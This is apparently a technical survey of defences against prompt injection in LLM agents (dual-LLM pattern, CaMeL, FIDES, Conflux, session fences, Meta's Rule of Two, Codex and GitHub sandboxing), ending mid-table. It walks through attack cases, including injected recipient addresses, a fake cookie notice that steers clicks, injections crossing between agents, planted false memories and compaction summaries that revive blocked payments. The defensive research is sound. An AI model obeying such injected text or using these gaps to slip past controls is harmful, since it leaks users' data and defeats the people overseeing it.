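| Choosing calls according to the text | Create a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting | 20 |

So in about four fifths of the tasks, the model that chooses the tool calls doesn't need to see the untrusted text, as long as something else can read it.

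### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison proposed splitting the agent in two, much as privilege separation splits OpenSSH's server. A *privileged* model has the tools and reads only trusted text, while a *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software called the controller relays requests between them. It stores whatever the quarantined model writes in a variable and passes the privileged model only the variable's name.

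Alice's summary would work like this:

1. The privileged model asks for her latest email, and the controller stores it as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the answer as VAR2 and reports only that the summary is ready.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to Alice, and the controller fills in the text.

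An injection in the email can hijack the quarantined model, but that model had no tools when it started reading. The privileged model can keep its tools because it never reads the email. The pattern therefore follows the rule of giving up permissions before an untrusted read, but only for the part of the agent that reads. Some coding products similarly give separate permissions to the job that reads and the job that writes changes.

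Willison allows one exception, which is that the privileged model may see an answer the controller can check, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use this for an agent that finds the month's invoices and emails them to accounting. A separate quarantined model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included, but could do the same with a fake invoice, and the file can't influence how the agent treats any other file.

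Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that passes quarantined text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

Two years later, he learned that the pattern also has a flaw. Suppose Alice asks the agent to send Bob a document, and both the document's name and Bob's address are in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address. An injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the address.

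### CaMeL: a program that tracks where values came from

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL in 2025 to fix this flaw. Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

The privileged model sees the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter in the harness runs the program and records each value's source and who may read it. Any value derived from another inherits its records. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. Here the policy always allows reading email, but allows sending it only to a trusted address.

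Suppose the email contains an injection telling the model to give Mallory's address as Bob's.

| Step in the program | Result | What the interpreter records or does |
|---|---|---|
| Get the last email | The email, with the injection | Marks it as untrusted |
| Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address | Mallory's address | Marks it as untrusted, because it came from the email |
| Send the reminder to that address | No email yet | Finds that the address isn't a known one and asks the user |

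If the quarantined model had returned an address the user already trusts, the agent would have sent the reminder without asking the user to confirm. The agent can still use the sending tool after reading untrusted input, which a fence would not allow. An injection can't add a second email, because the privileged model wrote the program, which sends only one, before the agent opened anything.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with an ordinary sandbox. If a sandbox permits outgoing email at all, an injection can make the agent send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message based on where its contents came from.

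### CaMeL's scores on AgentDojo

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each application's tools among several agents. A coordinating agent takes the user's request and assigns the work. The researchers ran 949 attacks per model and set no policies on the calls, so the results show only what the fixed programs achieve.

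| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The two strongest models resisted nearly all the attacks without help. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading much into GPT-5.5's perfect score, because adaptive attackers in a large public competition found attacks that worked on every frontier model tested.

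*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL on the original single-agent benchmark. But without attacks, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks, while Progent completed 59. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a much more favorable summary, saying that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks and keeps task performance comparable.

Part of the gap may come from how researchers set up the tools. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs a description of the output's format, which AgentDojo's tool descriptions leave out. Peters-Gill and colleagues added it, as CaMeL's designers had done, and found that CaMeL wasn't reasonably useful without it. *SecureClaw* connected CaMeL's published code to the benchmark through adapters, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

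Even with good descriptions, CaMeL makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step tasks about industrial equipment, it lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because the model had to commit to a program too early. Sometimes a tool's result showed that the task needed another step, which an ordinary agent would take but the program didn't include. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued anyway.

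### What a corrupted answer can still do

CaMeL's program determines which calls are possible, but the quarantined model still supplies many of the values in those calls, and an attacker may control that model's output.

An injection can still alter the text of a message whose recipient is fixed, as with the calendar assistant that emails the user's boss. A policy could require the text to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send any summary of untrusted emails.

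A false answer can also change which part of the program runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model can't see the screen, so its program has to handle everything that might appear there. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance that frontier models achieve without the split.

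Most of the programs that browse the web start by looking for a cookie notice and dismissing it with a click. Foerster and colleagues therefore put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model reported the fake notice's position, the agent clicked on it, and the browser went to the attacker's site. The attack added no action to the program, which already included a click on a cookie notice.

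Policies are little help here, because the same kind of click can log a user in, delete a file or open a malicious page. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the quarantined model's answers against the page's underlying code, and separately against a second model. They then designed an attack on each check. One attack alters an advertisement's pixels so that the quarantined model returns the wrong position along with a convincing explanation.

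The interpreter can also fail to record everything that influenced a value. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an untrusted email mentions a refund. If the email doesn't, the variable stays "no" and keeps its trusted mark, even though the email's author determined the outcome. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind, as Garby and colleagues had pointed out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* attributes this to features of Python that make data hard to follow, and recommends a smaller language designed for security.

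### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

The few attacks that still succeeded in Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark all exploited the boundary between two agents. Their example has three agents, each running CaMeL. A user asks the coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The applicant database contains an injected instruction to send the same information to an outside email address.

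1. The database agent returns the records as untrusted data. Its program is the same as it would be without the injection.
2. The coordinating agent has its quarantined model summarise the records, then pastes the summary into an instruction for the notification agent.
3. The notification agent treats that instruction as its user's request. Its privileged model reads the injection and writes a program that sends the Slack message and also the email.

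Every agent followed its own program, but the untrusted text was treated as trusted once it passed from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that almost any system of agents that call each other has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data. The proof assumes only that users can make requests in which one call depends on the result of another.

To fix this, they send instructions and data separately. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model gets only the names of the data. With this change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded, but completion on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points on average.

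### FIDES: labels that decide which calls remain

CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole program at the start. In FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the model chooses one call at a time, so later calls can depend on some of the earlier results. Kolluri and colleagues point out that both systems use the dual-LLM pattern to keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

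FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything made from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all the pieces may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Cem may read one document and Bob, Cem and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cem may read a summary of both. The model's context also has labels, and the calls the model writes inherit them.

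Before a tool call, the harness can apply two rules:

- **Trust:** a call with serious consequences may go ahead only if trusted data alone determined the choice of tool and its arguments.
- **Secrecy:** if *R* is the set of people who will receive some data and *S* is the set allowed to read them, then *R* ⊆ *S*.

The secrecy rule doesn't prevent an injection from causing a call, but it limits who can learn anything from the call. Developers can relax the trust rule for particular arguments, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting an untrusted message.

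The trust rule acts much like a fence when applied to an ordinary agent. Once an email enters the context, every later call counts as untrusted, and the harness refuses the consequential ones. FIDES delays this as long as possible. When a tool returns something less trusted than the context, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It hides only the parts that would lower the context's label, so the model might see an email's date but not its text.

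If the model needs to know what a variable contains, it can open it. The context then becomes untrusted and stays that way, so the agent loses its consequential tools through a one-way restriction. Or it can put a question to a quarantined model and limit the form of the answer. Suppose the user asks for a calendar event if any of the last three emails requests a meeting:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and the harness hides their text in a variable.
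2. A quarantined model reads them and answers yes or no to whether there is a request.
3. The planning model opens that answer.
4. If the answer is yes, a quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planning model creates an event from that variable without seeing the details.

The context technically becomes untrusted at step 3, because the author of an email may have chosen the answer, but a yes or no cannot contain instructions. FIDES includes each answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept a single yes or no and still reject free text. An attacker who controls the answer can put a false meeting in the calendar, but could do the same by openly asking for one, so the agent would pass Dongol's test for relative integrity.

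The proof behind FIDES covers only direct flows of secret data into places an attacker can see. Someone who watches which calls the agent makes, or in what order, may still learn something about the data. Costa and colleagues rejected the stronger guarantee of noninterference because it would effectively ban publicly visible calls after the agent has read anything secret.

### What FIDES stops and what it completes

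Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attackers succeeded 152 times against an undefended agent, 20 times against the tool filter, 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off, and 0 times against FIDES with its rules on.

That zero depends on two choices. Three attacks succeeded under AgentDojo's own scoring, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after checking them by hand. Across all the agents they tested, they discounted calls that the harness had blocked, messages that the policy allowed, and injections that only altered some text, so an altered summary doesn't count as a successful attack. They also labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a developer of a real agent won't know in advance where attackers will write.

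The results for ordinary tasks include an ordinary agent under the same kind of rules, which is close to a fence. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody attacks.

| Application | No defence | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules | Tasks where the calls depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
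| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 25.4 |

On average, an ordinary agent loses 42 points under the rules, and FIDES recovers only 8 of them. FIDES does worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks, where the rules allow many of the necessary tools even after an untrusted read, so hiding the text only hinders the agent. FIDES does better with a stronger model. With o1, an early reasoning model, it completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent grew to 16 points.

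Some of the failures are intentional. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which is also what an attacker who plants an injection wants, so FIDES blocks the payment. Others happened because GPT-4o mixed up variable names or made unnecessary calls. In one case, the agent completed a task that Costa and colleagues expected the rules to block. The user had asked it to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The model treated a large amount as suspicious enough and never opened the untrusted description, so the rules still allowed it to change the password.

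### Conflux: everyone who influenced an action must be allowed to do it

Costa et al.'s experiments treat all untrusted text alike, whether from a stranger or a colleague. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) instead has the harness keep a list of the people whose content has influenced the agent. This turns the NCSC's suggestion into a precise rule.

In their example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in a report by Ben. Ava chose the record and the tool, but the new value comes from Ben, so both of them influence the update. Let *C* be the set of people who influenced an action *a*, and let *P*(*u*, *a*) mean that the organisation's access-control system currently allows person *u* to do *a*. The harness allows *a* only if it knows everyone in *C*, *C* isn't empty, and

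*P*(*u*, *a*) holds for every *u* ∈ *C*.

| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| Ava and Ben may both update the record | Allow |
| Ava may update it, but Ben may not | Refuse |
| Ben's report contains an injection to delete the record, which only Ava may do | Refuse the deletion |
| The harness doesn't know who wrote the report | Refuse |

The harness doesn't have to recognise the injection. If Ben may update records, his report can still make the agent enter a false status, but he could have entered it himself. If the agent dropped to Ben's permissions, as the NCSC's wording suggests, Ava could use it to do things that he may do but she may not. Conflux requires both people to have permission for an action, so neither can use the agent to do something they couldn't do themselves.

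Reading can only take permissions away. If *X* ⊆ *Y*, any action that everyone in *Y* may take is also one that everyone in *X* may take. An outsider usually has no permissions in an organisation's systems, so after reading an outsider's email the agent can't take any action that the rule covers. Conflux then behaves just like a fence, and it helps only when the content comes from people who have some permissions of their own.

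Conflux is even less help to an agent that reads an email and answers it, the task that prompted the objection. It offers no guarantee for this task because its theorem doesn't cover messages. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt treat messages as disclosures, which have separate rules on visibility and consent.

Because permissions only shrink, the order of steps matters. An agent can carry out Ava's action first and then read Ben's document. If it next has to do something that only Ben may do, it needs a separate branch, because the first branch still contains Ava's content.

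### Conflux's guarantee and measurements

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt first show why the harness needs to know who wrote what. Two runs can have the same request and the same report, word for word, but in one the report's author is a colleague with permission to make the change, and in the other it is an attacker. A defence that sees only the text and always gives the same answer to the same input must either let the attacker through or block the colleague.

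Their main theorem states that no action goes ahead unless everyone who influenced it is authorised to perform it. It has five conditions:

1. Every action goes through the harness's check.
2. The harness records everyone who influenced the action, including people who affected the choice of tool or controlled what reached the model.
3. The software applies the rule exactly as stated.
4. The harness checks again immediately before acting, and carries out the same action that it checked.
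5. The list of people is complete enough to have no unknown entries, and it isn't empty.

The proof goes through the run step by step. A read can only add names to the list, and each action must pass the check against every name on the list at that moment.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. If Ava copies a stranger's text into a new document and the system records only her as the author, the list omits the stranger. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also describe an attacker who runs a gateway and influences the result without writing anything, by delivering an honest message from one person and holding back a message from another that contradicts it.

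A test of how much the quality of these records matters used 351 abstract cases and no language model. The task could be done safely in 208 cases, the harness should block it in 95, and the remaining 48 were open to attack.

| Whose permission the harness checks | People on the list, on average | Safe tasks allowed | Vulnerable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 1.00 | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
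| Everyone who might have written the content | 8.62 | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone confirmed to have contributed | 3.08 | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

With vague records, the harness wrongly refuses 35 safe tasks, or 17 percent. With authenticated records it refuses none, so its practicality depends mostly on whether an organisation can tell who wrote each piece of content. These numbers describe the rule and don't measure how a working agent would cope with refusals. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt ran Conflux on AgentDojo, but only on tasks that read data, so nobody yet knows how many useful actions it would allow or how many attacks it would stop in practice.

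### Compared with outright revocation

| Design | What an injection can still do | User tasks completed on AgentDojo | What people have to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | Distort the answer the user sees | 41.9% for the closest equivalent | A list of tools to revoke and of untrusted sources |
| CaMeL | Distort values and steer between planned steps | 29.9% in *SecureClaw*'s test | Output formats for every tool, and policies for calls |
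| FIDES | Distort values that the policy accepts as untrusted | 50.0% | Labels for all data, and policies for calls |
| Conflux | Cause any action that everyone involved may perform | Not measured | Reliable records of authorship, and correct access rights |

The percentages come from different experiments, so CaMeL's lower figure doesn't show that it is less useful than a fence. Comparing FIDES with the ordinary agent under the same rules is fairer, because Costa and colleagues ran both with the same model. That comparison suggests that hiding untrusted text can recover some of the tasks that revocation rules out, but with more machinery and more model calls.

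A fence has the strongest security of the four because it doesn't have to judge whether a call is acceptable. The other designs leave risky tools available and rely on people to label the data and write the policies correctly. The CaMeL paper lists this burden among the system's main limitations, in a passage that Willison quotes. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through himself.

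Labels are easiest to assign when a system already has the information they depend on. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, and trusting sender addresses that mail servers have authenticated. Both are approximations, since people forward emails and an honest sender can pass on an attacker's text. Conflux uses an organisation's existing access rights so that it doesn't have to write a new set of policies, but those rights were meant for people. An employee who is allowed to update any customer's record probably updates a few a day, but an injection in that employee's report could make an agent change thousands, and Conflux's basic rule would allow all of those changes.

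For a task like Alice's summary, where the agent doesn't have to do anything risky after reading, these designs add work and leave more for an attacker to use. They are worth using when the agent must act afterwards. CaMeL fits if the user's request already determines the steps, and FIDES fits if a short answer about the text is enough to choose the next step. None of them helps an agent that has to follow open-ended instructions in a stranger's email, because they are meant to prevent exactly that.

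## When permissions may come back: new sessions, memory and summarised context

An agent that permanently loses its tools while serving one request may be of little use for the next. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, tested this with Progent, which has a model write a policy from the user's request. They ran 60 sessions of two tasks each, without attacks. The agent completed the second task in 7 sessions when the first policy stayed in force, and in 41 when Progent wrote a new policy for each request.

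Servers avoid this problem by replacing processes. When a client disconnects from sshd, the child process that served it exits and its memory is lost, so the next client gets a new child. An agent's context is its nearest equivalent to that memory, because an injection stays in the context after the agent reads it.

### The session fence

Dongol applies the same idea to agents with a session fence. His monitor holds a set of tools *C* and removes the set *R* at every untrusted read. The session fence adds one rule:

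- **New session:** the model's context becomes empty, and *C* becomes *C* ∪ *N*, where *N* is the set of tools that a new session grants.

Nothing else may restore a tool in *R*.

Dongol compares two agents that repeat the same routine. In each round, the agent reads Alice's private daily report, posts it to her own workspace, then reads an email and shows it to her. Each agent also has a Send tool that could reach the attacker, but the routine never uses it. The first agent gets its tools back with each new report, while the second gets them back only by starting a new session.

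| Step | Tools return with each report | Tools return with a new session |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: the agent reads an email with an injection | The monitor revokes Send | The monitor revokes Send |
| Round 2 begins | The new report restores Send, and the old email is still in the context | The context is emptied, and Send returns |
| The model gets a chance to obey the email | It sends the new report to the attacker | The email is no longer there to obey |
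| Round 2: the agent reads the next email | The monitor revokes Send, too late | The monitor revokes Send |

The report that restores the tools in the first loop is genuine, so checking its source wouldn't help. Dongol also shows that the session fence provides relative integrity and relative robustness, while the first loop provides neither.

A new session doesn't delete the agent's other data. The plan can still keep an old email in a variable and use it later. But if a real agent shows that email to the model again, the text is back in the context, and the harness has to treat this as another untrusted read.

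Neither loop finishes, so a theorem about completed runs doesn't apply to them. For endless runs, the model must not keep obeying injections forever, a condition Dongol calls fairness. Formally, every injected call must lower some quantity that can't fall indefinitely.

Fairness rules out runs in which an email makes the model repeat a refused call forever, so that the agent never reaches the next report. The attacker would learn nothing from such a stall beyond what the plan reveals, but the definition of relative security would still count it as a leak. The definition requires a reference run with exactly the same secrets, and a reference agent that keeps going reads more reports than the stalled one.

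### Memory that outlives the session

Long-term memory, which many assistants use to remember their users' preferences, breaks the theorem's assumption that a new session clears everything untrusted. Dongol models SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT that Rehberger reported in 2024:

1. Alice asks ChatGPT about a web page, and an injection in the page makes it save an instruction to its long-term memory.
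2. The software loads that memory into every later conversation.
3. The saved instruction makes ChatGPT leak Alice's messages through the address of an image in each answer, as in EchoLeak.

In Dongol's model, the harness stops the agent from loading images once it has read a web page, and lets it load them again in a new session. This protection fails because the harness doesn't count loading saved memories as an untrusted read. It works again if the harness counts loading them as an untrusted read and revokes both image loading and the tool for saving memories.

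With this repair, an agent that loads its memory at the start of every session loses the ability to save memories before it has learned anything worth saving. The harness could instead treat the memory as trusted but refuse to save anything after an untrusted read. Dongol's model can't be used to assess this option, because in the model what the agent loads doesn't depend on what it saved.

Refusing to save would also have to cover memory managers, which are separate programs that read a conversation and decide what to keep. They run without a tool call from the agent, so a monitor that checks only those calls wouldn't stop them.

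### How often planted memories work

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested attacks in which a document makes an assistant save a false memory about its user, for instance that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain server. They paired documents with false memories in 700 combinations and measured three stages on six models:

- **Saving.** When the model managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5 percent of the false memories meant to change how an agent acts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5 percent. False memories about preferences and beliefs were easier to plant, at 99.8 and 64.2 percent.
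- **Retrieval.** A separate model chose which memories to load. It picked the false one in 90 to 98 percent of later conversations on a related subject, but in only 3 to 18 percent of unrelated ones.
- **Use.** In related agent tasks, the models acted on a retrieved false memory in 60 to 89 percent of cases.

For agent tasks on a related subject, the attack succeeded at all three stages in 3 to 66 percent of cases, depending on the model. Telling the model not to save such memories helped some models more than others. With one carefully tuned prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none. Kimi-K2.6 saved 6.2 percent of the false preferences and beliefs, but 64.6 percent once the attack was adapted to the prompt.

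A planted memory can affect many later tasks. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) joins AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences. Each task starts with a fresh context, and one of five memory systems carries information between tasks. The attacker alters a single tool result. The table shows the results for the 93 sequences that stayed within one application, using GPT-5.6-Luna and injections tuned to each memory system.

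| Memory system | Attack succeeds in the task that reads the injection | Later tasks that retrieve it | Later tasks in which the attack succeeds | Sequences with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19.4% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 24.7% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

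An agent that behaves well just after reading an injection may still be compromised. With Graphiti, the attack rarely worked at first but succeeded later in almost a third of the sequences. Deleting the planted entry may not help, because once an agent has acted on it, the record of that task can enter the memory too. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems.

A fuller memory weakened the attack. When sequences mixed applications and began with about 50 ordinary conversations in memory, the attack succeeded in at most 5.3 percent of later tasks, and in none with Letta.

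*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of about 50 percent for six classes of memory attack on two agents. According to the paper, these attacks persist partly because agents retrieve entries without checking where they came from. Neither *MemoryDojo* nor *Hidden in Memory* tested a harness that revokes tools when memory loads, so the evidence for that fix is Dongol's proof.

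### When a summary replaces the context

An injection can persist through a long session even if the agent has no long-term memory. When the context nears the model's limit, many harnesses have a model summarise the earlier conversation and then continue from the summary. This is called context compaction. It clears the old context, but the summary can repeat anything that was there, including the injection, so compaction doesn't count as a new session in Dongol's sense.

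The harness can also insert the summary as a user message. Fei and colleagues found this in all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in Claude Code and Codex. A system like Progent, which writes its policy from the latest user message, then reads the summary instead of the user's own words.

In one example, a user asks how much they spent in March. The agent reads a bank transaction containing an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent uses the summary to write a new policy, which allows one payment, to the attacker. In tests where GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, attacks after compaction succeeded in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 without it.

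Stronger models recognise injected instructions when they summarise. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the attacker's account or address in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. But they rarely flag false information that contains no instruction. In another test, the user gave their landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice and listed a different account in it. After the context was summarised, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies written from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while policies written from the user's messages never did.

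Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Suppose a system decides what to allow from text alone, with no separate record of who wrote which part. Let *p*<sub>L</sub> be the probability that it allows an account number when a legitimate source wrote the record containing it, and *p*<sub>A</sub> the probability when an attacker did. Then

*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV(*P*<sub>L</sub>, *P*<sub>A</sub>),

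where *P*<sub>L</sub> and *P*<sub>A</sub> are the probability distributions of the whole text in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the attacker's notice looks exactly like a real one, the distance is zero, and the system must accept both equally often.

### Keeping the user's words separate

Fei and colleagues therefore give the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, but the policy writer gets only what the user said:

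1. When a user message arrives, the harness attaches a cryptographic tag made with a key the agent can't read.
2. At compaction, trusted software copies the tagged messages word for word and signs the complete list in order.
3. Before Progent writes a new policy, a gate checks the tags, the order and that no message is missing. If a check fails, the agent gets an empty policy, which allows no calls.

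The checks on order and completeness matter because an attacker might replay an old request or leave out a cancellation. Across 40 attacked sessions, 7 attacks succeeded after compaction without the gate, and none succeeded with the gate in place while the agent read the summary. In a few sessions, the policy would still have allowed the attacker's call because the user hadn't said who should receive the money or message.

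A simpler filter can keep user messages and leave out anything labelled as a summary. OpenAI adopted this approach for the component of Codex that reviews risky actions. The researchers' own version worked as well as the gate inside a single process, but it accepted forged user messages from files the agent could edit. Such files are common. Claude Code, for example, loads a project's instruction file into a user message at the start of the next session, and an injected agent may be able to rewrite that file.

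Unlike a session fence, the gate lets permissions return while untrusted text is still in the context, as long as the user's own instructions require them. This resembles approving an exact call, and likewise protects the user only as far as they have specified what they want.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October, limits what an agent may combine in one session. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties:

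- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant with all three properties can read a malicious email (A), search the inbox (B) and send what it finds to the attacker (C). Its developer can remove A by letting it read email only from trusted senders, B by giving it no real data, or C by letting it write only to trusted recipients. If a task needs all three in one session, a person has to supervise the agent, or the developer needs another reliable check. Meta acknowledges that human approval works poorly for background tasks.

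The rule allows an agent to change its combination partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses outside communication when it starts using internal systems. A fence would revoke communication at the first web page, which would make most research impossible. Switching later, as in Meta's example, is safe only if the agent has no private data before the switch, including in its memory or the user's request. Otherwise an injection can make the agent send out private data it already holds, as it can with Dongol's middle lock.

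Meta defines a new session as one with a fresh context window, which isn't enough for an agent with memory. Suppose one session has A and C, reads a malicious page and saves a note. The next has B and C and takes no new untrusted input, but it loads the note. The note is itself untrusted input, so the second session has all three properties, and the two sessions together complete the attack even though each appears to follow the rule.

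### What "irreversible" can mean for an agent

An agent that serves many requests can't give up its tools forever, but it can give them up for the rest of a session. The session ends only when no untrusted text can reach the model without being marked as untrusted. Anything carried into the next session, such as a memory, a file or a summary, needs a record of where it came from, and the agent must lose its risky tools again whenever it loads untrusted material.

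The harness has to make that record when it saves the text. Fei and colleagues cite Yedidel Louck's proof that once an agent has summarised or repeated a memory, no later check of the memory's content or history is enough.

Carrying over only the user's own messages may have little effect on how many tasks an agent completes. In the 40 sessions that Fei and colleagues tested, an agent that restarted this way with the gate completed 26 tasks, compared with 27 without compaction and 19 when it also received the summary as a tool result. One attack succeeded after the restart, and it had also succeeded without compaction. The tasks were short, and the agent could reread any documents it needed. Restarting would probably hurt performance more in a project where hours of earlier work exist only in the context.

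## Coding agents that lose network access and secrets after setup

A coding agent needs the internet mostly at the start, to download the packages its project depends on. After that it can often read code, edit it and run tests offline, so it can give up network access and secrets after setup, much as a daemon gives up privileges. OpenAI's Codex does this when it runs in the cloud. GitHub's workflow agents never get permission to change a repository, and a separate job makes the changes for them. On a developer's own computer, Codex and Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, but the restrictions don't necessarily last for the whole session.

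### Codex in the cloud

When a developer gives Codex a task in the cloud, it runs in an isolated container that OpenAI manages. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases:

| | Setup phase | Agent phase, by default |
|---|---|---|
| What runs | A setup script | The model and the commands it chooses |
| Internet access | Full | None |
| Secrets, such as access tokens | Available | Removed |
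| Untrusted content | Packages from outside | The project's files and the packages' documentation |

Both restrictions take effect before the model reads the project, like the early lock in Dongol's examples. They don't depend on the model's output, so an injection can't remove them by changing that output.

OpenAI illustrates the danger with the example of a developer asking Codex to fix a GitHub issue (a bug report or request). The issue contains an instruction to run a command that sends the latest commit message to an attacker's server. Under the default settings, the command would fail because Codex has no network access. Codex couldn't open the issue's web page either, so the developer would have to paste in the text.

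Whoever configures the environment can turn on internet access for the agent phase. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, they can allow every domain, write their own list, or start from a preset list of about 70 domains that developers commonly download from. They can also block the types of request that normally submit data. The preset list includes GitHub and the main package registries, where almost anyone can publish, so an agent limited to those domains can still read a stranger's instructions. The EchoLeak attack showed that a request to an approved domain can end up at a different one.

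### Packages that arrive before the restriction

The setup phase downloads third-party code while the container still has internet access and secrets. Many package managers let a package run its own code during installation. A malicious package could therefore send the secrets to an attacker before the agent starts, without any prompt injection, and removing network access and secrets afterward couldn't undo the leak.

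Unlike ping, a setup script can't drop its permissions before reading untrusted input, because it needs the internet to download packages. Its author can at least give it only the secrets those downloads require.

The packages also stay in the container. Their code may run again when the agent tests the project, this time without internet access by default, and their documentation may contain an injection. OpenAI gives a package's README file as an example of a possible source.

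Removing a secret doesn't necessarily remove every copy of it. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes a setup script that writes a GitHub token into Git's configuration so it can download private packages. Unless something deletes that configuration, the token is presumably still there when the agent starts.

The thread also shows how the phases can frustrate users. During the early preview, downloads failed mid-task because the internet was already off. The developer with the private packages had moved the download into the setup script, but reported that Codex wasn't passing the secrets to it properly. In another thread, *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a developer needs keys for outside services while the agent works. The options discussed include storing the keys as ordinary environment variables, which the agent can read,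 and starting a key-management system during setup, which the developer considers too complex. These are complaints from a few users, so they don't show how common the problem is.

One reply suggests putting such services behind tools, so that ordinary code uses the key and the model never sees it. OpenAI now supports something similar for developers who build their own agents. Its documentation recommends a credential broker, a program outside the agent's environment that adds the secret to approved requests as they leave. As with OpenSSH's private key, a hijacked agent could still misuse approved requests but couldn't steal the secret.

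### GitHub's separate write job

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs when something happens in a code repository. By default, everything in an action runs in the same trust domain, according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), so a hijacked agent there could read authentication secrets and contact any server. GitHub designed its Agentic Workflows to prevent this. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, such as sorting new issues or updating documentation, and a compiler turns the description into a series of jobs with separate permissions. GitHub (2026) announced a public preview in June and named Carvana and Marks & Spencer among the users.

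GitHub's *Security Architecture* gives the order of the jobs. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Job | Permissions | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read-only access to GitHub, and network access to approved domains | The task, the code, issues and comments |
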